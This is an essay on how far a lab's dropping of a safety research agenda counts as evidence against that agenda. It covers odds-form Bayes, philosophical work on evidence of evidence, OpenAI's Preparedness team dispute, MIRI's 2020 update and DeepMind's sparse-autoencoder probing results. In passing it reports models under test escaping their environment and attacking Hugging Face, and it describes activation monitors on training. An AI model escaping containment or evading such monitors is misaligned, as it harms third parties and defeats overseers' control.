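# How much evidential weight a frontier lab's abandonment of a research agenda deserves

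## What it means for a lab to drop a research agenda

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They also fund research on how to keep those models safe, much of it organised into agendas. A research agenda is a sustained programme of work based on one idea about how to reach a stated aim. For example, researchers might try to catch a model's deception by reading its internal activity, or use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. A lab abandons an agenda when it decides to stop or sharply cut its own work on it, whatever the reason.

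When a lab drops a research agenda, people outside the lab have to judge how much that should lower their estimate of the chance that the agenda works. A doctoral student may have two years left on a thesis in the same area, or a foundation may be paying several university groups to develop the same method.

On one reading, a lab's decision to drop an agenda reflects results or experience that outsiders lack. A frontier lab can try a method on models that nobody else can inspect, at a scale few others can afford, and its researchers see the failed runs as well as the published ones. Some of them have spent years on the method and will be reluctant to give it up. On this view, if such a group drops the method, it has probably learned that the method does not work, and outsiders can learn something from the decision without seeing the results.

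On the other reading, outsiders learn something about the company from an abandonment but hardly anything about the idea, because a lab may stop for non-evidential reasons, which do not depend on whether the agenda works. It may lose the two people who understood the agenda, or need its computing power for a product launch. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control very capable AI before such AI arrived. An analysis in Lawfare took the best explanation to be that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, an explanation that does not involve research results.

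### Five events that pass for abandonment

Headlines about a lab "dropping" or "axing" safety research can refer to at least five different events. These can happen alone or together, and some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

A lab can lower an agenda's priority. Fewer people work on it, its share of computing power shrinks, and good new hires join other teams. This is very hard to see from outside, because the team still exists and may have a year's worth of papers yet to publish. Outsiders usually find out only if the lab tells them, as Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did in 2025 when they cut back their work on sparse autoencoders (networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once).

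Dissolving the team is much easier to see, because employees know the organisation chart, some of them leave and post about the change, and reporters hear of it. But the team's work can continue without the team. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, The Decoder reported that the company would integrate the team's work into its general safety research.

Staff can also move into other teams, whether or not the old team keeps its name. Such moves are fairly easy to follow through job titles, professional profiles and the author lists of later papers, but it is harder to tell what the person now works on. A researcher who joins a product group may apply the old method to a model with millions of users, or may never use it again. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports a July 2026 merger that leaves both possibilities open.

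A lab may also stop publishing on an agenda. Outsiders notice this late, because papers often come out months after the experiments. Silence is to be expected if the lab has abandoned the agenda, but also if the agenda has become valuable enough to keep secret.

Ending the work means that nobody at the lab runs the experiments or maintains the code any more. This event matters most to the student and the foundation, but they cannot observe it directly. Unless the lab announces it, they have to infer it from the other four events, job advertisements, public code and whether the safety documents for new models still mention the method.

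By the definition above, a lab abandons a research agenda only if it ends the work or sharply cuts its priority. A dissolved team, a reorganization or a gap in publications is at most a sign of abandonment.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team is a hard case because the two sides disagree on whether it still exists. The team worked on AI threats that could become extremely severe. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, an OpenAI job advertisement that was online in mid-July 2026, listed the team's tasks as tracking and predicting what frontier models can do and how prone they are to misbehave, keeping safeguards on pace with extreme threats, and setting targets for those safeguards by maintaining the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses this document to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

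In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, relayed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of its stock-market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, drew on the same report and added that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, would stay at the company to focus on AI systems that improve themselves. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their controlled environment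 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The same statement appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Engadget apologised for the first version of its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and wrote that, as it understood matters, the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

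Counting the outlets on each side would be a mistake, because their many articles rely on very few sources. The first articles all relied on the Financial Times, and the later ones relied on one statement from a spokesperson. Engadget gave no source for its understanding that only the head had changed.

The two accounts also differ by less than the headlines suggest. As Constantin noted, neither disputes that senior staff within existing teams were assigned biological and cyber risk, but OpenAI denies that this amounts to disbanding anything. Several research leaders who are each responsible for a subject and all report to the head of safety could be a team without its own head, or what remains after a team has been disbanded. An outsider trying to tell which would want to know whether those people still share a budget and a plan, and the spokesperson's statement does not cover that.

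OpenAI's job pages support its version only slightly, because companies leave old text on such pages for months. The listing for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, which was online on 10 August, after the reported closure and before the press reports, still described the Preparedness team in the present tense. The listing for *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* opens with the same description.

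The team's work is easier to trace than the team itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The company had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. It had also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment the model reads or writes), with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. It had covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August, about a week after the team had supposedly closed.

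So the measuring and safeguarding continued, at considerable expense, on both OpenAI's account of the team and the Financial Times'. A reader who took "disbanded" to mean that OpenAI had given up on testing models for dangerous capabilities would have been wrong. OpenAI may still do the work less well under the new arrangement. Constantin pointed out that no single team now holds the whole picture. In the July advertisement, OpenAI had described its threat modeller as a "central node" between technical, governance and policy staff, with responsibility for the company's overall approach to forecasting risks. If separate owners each watch one subject, they could miss a threat that crosses subjects.

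### Three claims an abandonment might support

Now suppose a lab spends eighteen months trying to catch deceptive models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to detect one property from a model's internal activity. The lab then unambiguously ends the project. What does an outsider now have evidence for?

The lab's decision to drop its work on lie-detection probes may show that this version of the method fails. The lab trained its probes on a particular set of lies from one model, and they missed too many lies of other kinds. Another group might fix that with better training data or a different type of probe.

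A much larger claim is that the whole agenda fails, meaning that it would not reach its stated aim even with reasonable further effort by anyone. For the probes, this would mean that no amount of sensible work would make them reliable enough to catch deception. If the whole agenda fails, every version of it fails too. But the failure of one version, or even three, does not show that the whole agenda fails, since most of it may be unaffected.

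Or the agenda may be a poor use of this lab's resources, even if it works. The lab has a limited number of people who can do such work, and it may expect more from them on something else. The same agenda could still be worth pursuing elsewhere. A university group with no product to ship, for example, might sensibly carry on with a method that has a one-in-ten chance of success.

A lab's decision to drop an agenda is most directly evidence about whether the agenda is worth the lab's resources, since the lab has just acted on its judgement of that, rightly or wrongly. Concluding that the version it tried fails requires the further premise that poor results drove the judgement. Concluding that the whole agenda fails also requires that the results would carry over to versions the lab never tried. Commentary on a lab's exit tends to draw these conclusions without establishing either premise.

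In the Preparedness episode, OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. One badly wrong forecast of one model's abilities does not show that nobody can forecast dangerous abilities, and OpenAI responded by monitoring more. The reason OpenAI reportedly gave for the reorganisation, streamlining before a listing, concerns only resources.

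### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is simplest with odds. The odds that an agenda fails are the probability that it fails divided by the probability that it works. A 50% chance of failure is odds of 1 to 1, or even odds, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1.

In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of failure after the news = odds of failure before the news × likelihood ratio

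The likelihood ratio is the probability that the lab would abandon the agenda if the agenda fails, divided by the probability that the lab would abandon it if it works.

Counting cases shows why it is right to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 of 200 agendas fail and 100 work, so the odds are even before any news. Labs then drop 60 of the failing agendas and 20 of the working ones. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, which is 3.

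| | Agenda fails | Agenda works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab drops it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Lab keeps it | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

An agenda that a lab has dropped belongs in the top row, where 60 of the 80 agendas fail and 20 work. Learning that a lab has dropped an agenda therefore raises the odds of failure from 1:1 to 3:1 and lowers the chance that the agenda works from 50% to 25%.

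This result depends only on the ratio of the rate at which labs drop failing agendas to the rate at which they drop working ones. If labs dropped 6% of failing agendas and 2% of working ones, abandonment would be much rarer, but the answer would still be 25%. If they dropped both kinds equally often, the ratio would be 1 and abandonment would not be evidence either way. It is easy to overlook how often a lab drops working agendas. If a lab drops 90% of its failing agendas but also 60% of its working ones, the ratio is only 1.5, and a reader who began at even odds should end at a 40% probability that the agenda works.

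The conclusion also depends on how likely the agenda seemed to work beforehand. Someone with good independent grounds for thinking it 80% likely to work starts with odds of failure of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, which leaves a 57% chance that it works. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from an abandonment is and still disagree about whether the agenda is likely to work.

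The two readings of abandonment imply different likelihood ratios. The ratio is well above 1 if labs mostly stop because they have seen an agenda fail, but close to 1 if they mostly stop for reasons that would have been just as likely to end a working agenda.

Anyone who uses the formula has to hold both the claim under test and the evidence fixed. The claim matters because the ratio for "this version fails" will usually be higher than the ratio for "the whole agenda fails". The evidence has to be what the outsider observed, which in August 2026 was a newspaper report that a team had gone, and a denial. Companies reorganise teams whether their work is going well or badly, so the ratio for such a report is lower than the ratio for a confirmed end to the work. A reader who multiplies by 3 because of the headline is using the ratio for a different event.

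## The argument that dropping an agenda reveals private evidence of failure

People who take a lab's exit as bad news for an idea are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The lab holds evidence about the agenda that outsiders lack.
2. The lab would have continued if that evidence had been good.
3. The lab stopped because of that evidence.
4. The evidence concerns the agenda, and not only the way this lab carried it out.

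The conclusion is only that the agenda probably fails, because outsiders are never certain of any premise, and doubt about even one brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### The case for and against each premise

Frontier labs almost always hold some private evidence about their own agendas. An outsider who pays to use a closed model sees its output but not its internal activity, so only the company can test a method that reads that activity. When OpenAI ran such classifiers on the unreleased Astra, nobody else could have learned how often they raised false alarms. Labs also gain private evidence from failed runs and very large experiments.

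But having access to models and computing power is different from using them. A lab with an enormous computing budget may have given three researchers a tiny share of it, while university groups working on openly released models together ran more of the relevant experiments. Even then, outsiders don't know what the three researchers tried, though they can roughly estimate how much private evidence there is from the size of the team and how long it worked.

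The claim that the lab would have continued if the results had been good is most plausible when it has already invested heavily. That investment leaves behind code, data and trained staff, which make the next experiment cheaper, though money already spent is not in itself a reason to spend more. The researchers also have reputations tied to the method.

But the people whose reputations are at stake often do not make the decision. An executive may cancel a promising project because another looks more promising, or because the lab has raised its continuation threshold, the probability of success below which it stops funding an agenda. A defender of the argument can reply that labs do support safety methods they believe in. For example, OpenAI accepted the extra computation needed to monitor Astra. This reply is much more convincing for methods a lab needs right away than for research that might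 be useful in five years and needs people a product team also wants.

If the lab would have continued given good results, then stopping shows that it didn't have them, but it may not have had bad ones either. For example, a team might have spent eighteen months building tools without yet running the decisive experiment. The lab is more likely to have responded to evidence if the researchers who ran the experiments made the decision themselves, and if neighbouring projects under the same managers kept their funding. Slow progress by a good team that tried hard is also evidence against the agenda, but it is weaker than a failed test, because progress is often slow at first even on problems that people eventually solve.

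The hardest part of the argument is showing that the evidence concerns the agenda and not just the lab's execution. A frontier lab may be the group best placed to do the work, which supports the argument. If it failed with excellent engineers, the largest models and several years of work, others should not assume they would do better. Yet several attempts inside one lab are not independent, because they tend to share code, training data and a view of what the problem is. One poor choice of dataset could make them all fail. A lab can guard against this by asking a second team to repeat the work with different tools, or by finding out why the method fails. If the lab discovers that its models do not store a property in any form a linear probe could detect, other groups should expect the same trouble with similar models, but they can infer far less from a disappointing score with no explanation.

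### The dispute over evidence of evidence

A lab's decision to drop an agenda is evidence that the lab has bad results, and bad results are evidence that the agenda fails. The argument concludes from these two premises that the decision is evidence that the agenda fails. Philosophers have argued for well over a decade about when this kind of inference is legitimate.

The debate began with a slogan from Richard Feldman's 2007 essay on religious disagreement, quoted in Tal and Comesaña's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*: "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P." Feldman had in mind a theist and an atheist who each have a private insight they cannot share. He argued that each must still take the other's insight into account, since each knows it exists. Eder (2025), in *Learning from Others' Evidence*, describes another of his examples, in which two detectives have good evidence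 against different suspects. Feldman thought that both should suspend judgement when each learns that the other has such evidence, but not what it is.

Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, replied with a counterexample. Someone draws a card from a full deck, and John knows which card it is. An onlooker learns only that the card is black. This makes it more likely that John knows the card is the ace of spades, which would prove that it is an ace. But it gives the onlooker no more reason to think the card is an ace, since 1 in 13 cards is an ace both in the full deck and among the black cards. Similarly, a rumour that a lab's last experiments were about scale makes it more likely that the lab found a problem with scale, but may make other problems less likely by the same amount. The overall chance of a fatal flaw would then stay the same.

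Fitelson also considered the news and the other person's evidence together, and found that the combination does not always support the conclusion. If Joe has a full head of white hair, he is probably over 35, and being over 35 is some evidence of baldness. But since he has a full head of hair, he is not bald. Similarly, a lab might announce that it was stopping because a partner had got the method to work. Outsiders could infer that the lab's own results had been poor, but they would also learn that the agenda works.

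Feldman later settled for a weaker principle. If someone has evidence that another person has evidence for a claim, then the first person has at least some evidence for the claim too. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, showed that this principle has no counterexamples, but only because it is so easy to satisfy. For example, "the card is black" implies that the card is not the jack of hearts, which slightly raises the chance that it is an ace. More generally, any piece of news E implies "E or the claim is true", and that statement supports the claim. An outsider can therefore always find some support for the view that an agenda fails, even when the news as a whole does not make failure more likely.

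In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, Roche changed the card example so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black now doubles the chance that John has proof of an ace, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but still does not change the chance that the card is an ace. Tal and Comesaña concluded that it matters whether evidence exists, not whether a particular person has it. A lab's superior access makes it more likely to have found any flaw that exists, but does not make a flaw more likely to exist, so outsiders should not lower their estimate of the agenda just because the lab was in a position to know.

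### Two ways to repair the principle

Roche's own repair uses the idea of screening off. One piece of evidence screens off another if the other becomes uninformative once the first is known. For example, an outdoor thermometer reading screens off a neighbour's remark that it is cold if the neighbour was only reading the same thermometer. Applied to labs, Roche's condition is that learning that the lab dropped an agenda must not make failure less likely, either among agendas with bad results or among those without. If this condition holds, and each of the two steps holds, then dropping the agenda is evidence that it fails.

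Tal and Comesaña accepted that this works but objected that it does so by brute force, and that the two steps can sometimes be joined even when Roche's condition fails. For example, learning that a card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs raises the chance of an ace to one half, though the condition fails. They proposed a simpler test, under which evidence that there is evidence counts unless it is also a defeater, meaning that it cancels the support the existence of that evidence would otherwise give.

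Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, answered with a counterexample that passes their test. Someone is 85% sure that a meeting is at 3:30 and learns that a colleague, John, is confident that it is. John's confidence raises the chance that he has strong evidence from two thirds to nine tenths, and strong evidence would raise the probability of a 3:30 meeting to 90%. There is no defeater. Yet learning of John's confidence lowers the probability of a 3:30 meeting to 81%, because in Roche's invented numbers the things John is not confident about turn out to be true 27 times in 28. McCutcheon (2019), in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, argued that Roche's objection does not refute their principle but offered another that does.

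Roche's condition is the safer guide. When it fails, an exit may still be evidence, but an outsider has to work out the probabilities.

### When bad news for the lab is bad news for the agenda

This example again uses 200 agendas, of which 100 fail and 100 work. All the numbers are invented. Labs get bad results on 80 of the failing agendas and 20 of the working ones, so an agenda with bad results has an 80% chance of failing. The example compares two ways labs might decide what to drop.

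In the first case, labs decide by results. They drop three quarters of the agendas with bad results and one quarter of the others. Among agendas with similar results, they are no more likely to drop a failing one than a working one. In the second case, labs drop an agenda only when key staff leave, which happens to 20 of the failing agendas and 20 of the working ones. A depleted team usually does poor experiments, so 15 of each 20 also have bad results.

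| | All agendas | Dropped because of results | Dropped because of staff losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 80 of 100 fail | 60 of 75 fail | 15 of 30 fail |
| No bad results | 20 of 100 fail | 5 of 25 fail | 5 of 10 fail |
| Total | 100 of 200 fail | 65 of 100 fail | 20 of 40 fail |

In both cases, an outsider who hears that a lab has dropped an agenda should raise the probability of bad results from 50% to 75%, and one who knows only that results were bad should put the chance of failure at 80%. But the news that the agenda was dropped raises the probability of failure from 50% to 65% when labs decide based on results, and leaves it at 50% when they decide based on staff losses.

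Roche uses a theorem by Tomoji Shogenji that shows where the difference comes from. It splits the change in the probability of failure into two parts. One part passes through the bad results:

(0.75 − 0.50) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.15

The first bracket is the rise in the probability of bad results, and the second is how much more often agendas fail with bad results than without them. This gives 15 percentage points in both cases. The other part is a correction for anything the decision indicates about the agenda beyond whether the results were bad. It is zero when labs go by results, because 80% of the agendas with bad results fail whether or not the lab drops them, and likewise 20% of the others. When labs go by staff losses, the correction is:

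0.75 × (0.50 − 0.80) + 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.20) = −0.15

This cancels the whole effect. The bad results at the labs that lost staff came mostly from poor execution, so they are much weaker evidence about the idea than bad results usually are. Someone who established only that the lab had bad results would have overlooked this.

### An outsider who has the lab's full evidence

An outsider who has all of the lab's evidence learns nothing more about the agenda from the lab's decision to drop it. The decision is informative only because it is evidence of what the lab knew, so counting it on top of the lab's results would count the same evidence twice.

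Full evidence has to include more than a table of scores. In the example with staff losses, the bad results screen off the decision only when combined with the news that the team had fallen apart. Researchers also learn things they do not write down, such as how often they had to adjust a method by hand before it gave a sensible answer. And an outsider may have all the data but be worse at reading it than the people who produced it, in which case the lab's decision can still be informative as an expert's opinion of the data.

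In *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, Moretti uses Shogenji's and Roche's work to show that an expert's assertion raises the probability of the claim in ordinary cases in natural science and mathematics. He is responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that an expert's word gives a layperson reasons to believe a claim but no evidence for it. Moretti sets aside predictions that can make themselves come true, such as a famous economist's announcement that share prices are about to fall. A lab's exit can have a similar effect, because funders may then leave too, and nobody develops a method that could have worked. A lab that stops work has also asserted less than Moretti's expert, who states the claim outright.

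Eder raises the further difficulty that experts with different values can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data. Researchers cannot examine every relationship in a dataset, and their values influence which ones they look for. Her example is a study of children of divorced parents that found no overall link between how well the children could take another person's perspective and how well they adjusted. A researcher who thinks that one way of life is best for everyone might accept the average, whereas one who doubts this would look for differences within the group. Likewise, a company that needs one lie detector for all its users may count a poor average score as bad news, while an academic interested in one kind of lie might find the same results encouraging.

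### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies alignment, the problem of making very capable AI pursue the aims its makers intend. It is not a frontier lab and has no product to sell, so its decisions can be used to test the argument without the usual commercial complications. In 2017 it started a research programme that it hoped would provide new foundations for AI. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the thinking behind the programme, appealed for software engineers to join, and said why the institute would keep its research private by default.

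In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares said he did not know whether the cause was poor implementation by MIRI, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Many at the institute, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the work. Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported, more mildly, "less concrete progress than we expected" and said the institute was scaling the work back.

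The argument from private evidence looks strong at first in MIRI's case. Outsiders had seen very little of the three years' work, and MIRI would almost certainly have continued if the results had been good, because this was the research its leaders had been most excited about. A lack of money does not explain the change. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone that year, and it held no formal winter fundraiser, partly because donors had already given so much. The pandemic had moved most of its operations out of Berkeley, but many of the researchers who moved found that they worked better in their new surroundings.

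It is less clear whether the decision responded to bad results. Soares gave slow progress as part of the reason, by which he meant that AI with general human-level abilities might arrive before work at that pace could produce useful results. Someone who expected such AI decades later could have seen the same progress and carried on. The decision therefore depended partly on a forecast of when AI would arrive, which has no bearing on whether the theory is sound.

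The argument fails because it can't show whether the evidence concerned the agenda or MIRI's execution of it, and Soares said that he did not know. The agenda fails if its theory is flawed, or if the subject is too difficult for others to overcome with reasonable further effort, but not if MIRI only implemented it poorly. The people with all the private evidence could not choose between these explanations, so outsiders had no basis for choosing either.

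They could still learn something from the admission. Suppose a group like MIRI would lose hope within three years in 95% of agendas that fail, and in 70% of those that would eventually work, because foundational research is slow. These numbers, also invented, give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. An outsider who had given the programme a 20% chance of working would lower that to about 16%. The admission is better evidence for the narrower claim that a small, well-funded group is unlikely to complete work of this kind in three years. That could help a donor decide whether to fund a similar attempt.

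MIRI's freedom from commercial pressure makes the admission more credible. As a charity, it also had reason to avoid telling its donors that its main project had gone badly. But its leaders were already pessimistic about most approaches to alignment, and pessimists are more likely to give up on an idea that works. I would be inclined to discount their verdict heavily if it were about somebody else's research, but they had lost hope in the approach they had favoured themselves.

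 The verdict therefore deserves more weight than the same people's doubts about other groups' proposals.

A researcher who wanted to try something similar would have got little practical help. MIRI had described the approach only broadly, as a search for foundations that did not rely on the usual methods of machine learning, so it was hard to tell which later ideas counted as the same agenda. Because MIRI had chosen secrecy before it knew how the work would turn out, its silence about the details did not indicate what had gone wrong. Even a short list of what the staff had tried and where each attempt failed would have helped outsiders judge whether the theory or its implementation was at fault.

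## When the lab publishes its reasons: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

MIRI told outsiders that its programme had disappointed but said very little about what its staff had tried. In March 2025, by contrast, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the experiment that had discouraged them, their reasons for moving on from sparse autoencoders, and several things they still could not explain.

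Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a model does from its internal activity. In April 2024 Google DeepMind said its mechanistic interpretability team had two main goals, which were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Less than a year later the team lowered the priority of that basic research and turned to other projects. Outsiders could read the decision and most of the evidence for it, so the case shows how much a lab's decision adds to evidence that is already public.

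### How sparse autoencoders and linear probes work

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. People can rarely interpret a single activation, because the model seems to spread each concept over many activations, each of which it also uses for many other concepts.

An SAE rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the two steps, where x is the original list:

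f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns x into f, whose entries are the strengths of the features. The function σ sets weak entries to zero. The second step rebuilds an approximation of the original, x̂, by adding up one fixed pattern of activations for each active feature. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

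The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers don't specify which features the SAE should find. After training, a person or another model reads the passages where a feature is most active and guesses what it represents. Many researchers hoped the features would be the concepts used by the model being studied, so that anyone could tell from the active features which concepts it was using.

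To train a linear probe, a researcher starts with a known property. She collects examples that have it and examples that lack it, then trains weights w so that the score w·x + b is high when the property is present. Probes take very little compute, but they detect only the property the researcher chose to look for. They can also pick up any accidental difference between the two sets of examples, such as punctuation.

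### The harmful-intent experiment

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, which does not show whether the features are useful. The DeepMind team therefore looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs might outperform simpler methods.

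The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' chatbot prompts. The hard part was generalising to kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The researchers expected SAEs to help because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features, such as "violence" or "danger", should have little room to learn accidental patterns, whereas an ordinary linear probe can draw on every activation.

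They ran the test on a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an openly released Google model. For training, they took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They also added jailbreaks, which are text designed to keep a model from refusing. To make some harmless requests look harmful, they wrapped harmful text in innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained.

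The final test used an out-of-distribution set, with examples from different datasets than the training data. It included two jailbreaks and two innocent wrappers not used in training. One of the wrappers was a request to repeat the text in capitals. The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The team scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it misranked roughly one pair in a thousand. A working monitor could do worse, because it needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and AUROC does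 not depend on the threshold chosen.

The researchers built several kinds of SAE detector. The simplest used a single feature. Others, called k-sparse probes, combined k features, with k between 2 and 50. The researchers also trained a linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction, to see whether it had lost information the task needed.

| Detector | Prompts like the training data | Out-of-distribution prompts |
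|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Best single SAE feature | Too weak to fit the training set | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| Several SAE features | Near perfect with enough features | Below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0018 worse than on the activations | 0.048 worse than on the activations |

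With several features, the SAE detectors did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on new kinds, where the team had predicted they would do especially well.

Smith and colleagues described the gap as larger in the post's opening summary than in its detailed results. In the summary, they wrote that k-sparse probes needed about 20 features to fit the training data and did distinctly worse out of distribution. In the detailed results, they wrote that five or more features largely closed the gap, although a small one usually remained. They also called the probe on the reconstruction "significantly worse" in the summary but "slightly worse" in the results. Even a small gap is a clear loss against a method that scored 0.999, but someone who read only the summary would probably think the gap was larger than it was.

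The researchers also checked whether their training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations, so they trained new ones from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it, or trained them a little further. Both methods helped by similar amounts. The team reported that fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Further variations, such as resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, made no clear difference.

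SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they removed this and similar formatting differences. This biased the comparison somewhat against SAEs, since the linear probe was trained on data that SAEs had helped clean. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought they could have found the problems without SAEs, given more time.

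### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the poor result. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. Their SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. The SAEs might also have represented misleading patterns as clearly as real signs of harm, so that nothing would steer a detector built from a few features toward the real signs. Smith and colleagues guessed that the truth was a mixture of these. Better training might fix badly learned concepts, but it could not make harmful intent a simple combination of a few concepts.

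The DeepMind team called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also reported disappointing results. Farrell and colleagues had tried SAEs for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues had tried them for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The successes mostly involved narrow or artificial settings. No single failure counted for much, because SAEs might have been unsuited to that task. But if SAEs were a big step forward, the team argued, it should have been easier to find a convincing case where they beat simple methods.

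*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest of the parallel studies. It tested SAE probes in difficult conditions, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and unfamiliar prompts. SAE probes sometimes won on single datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods and using whichever worked best brought no consistent improvement. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but repeatedly saw promising early results disappear once they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

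That paper is less independent of DeepMind's decision than it looks, since its five authors include Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, both members of the DeepMind team. An outsider who treats the paper and the team's own experiment as separate evidence is partly counting the same researchers' work twice. Some evidence favored SAEs. Smith and colleagues reported that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But they noted that Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent advantage for this technique over a stronger type of probe.

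The team concluded that SAEs and their close relatives were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and plausibly never would. They speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But they said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and that other people should continue some of the work. They might return to it themselves if they saw an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the core problems. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. So they were judging the current versions of SAEs and the best use of their own time, and they explicitly declined to rule out that someone could make the agenda work.

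In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation held soon after the post, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research asked Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, whether the team had given up on SAEs. "Basically," Nanda said, to laughter, and then explained at length that SAEs remained one of several useful tools. Someone who heard only "basically" would have drawn a much stronger conclusion than the team had.

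### Whether the experiment tested SAEs at all

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had misread its own experiment. He expected that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, detectors built from a few of those concepts might still generalise no better than ordinary linear probes. If so, the experiment would test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this was worth knowing but not really about SAEs.

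He thinks a fairer test would let a person look at the features and decide which ones the detector may use. A researcher who understood that one feature tracked question marks could exclude it. DeepMind selected the features for its detectors automatically, so this step didn't use the understanding that SAEs are supposed to provide. The team did use that understanding to clean the data, but the cleaner data helped the linear probe too.

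Marks also distinguished two lessons one might draw when a simple method beats an SAE. The first is that SAEs are worse than people thought. The second is that the task never needed interpretability, which lowers the value of the whole field and not just of SAEs. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary classifier unless someone studies what it has found. On that view, the success of linear probes mostly supports the second lesson.

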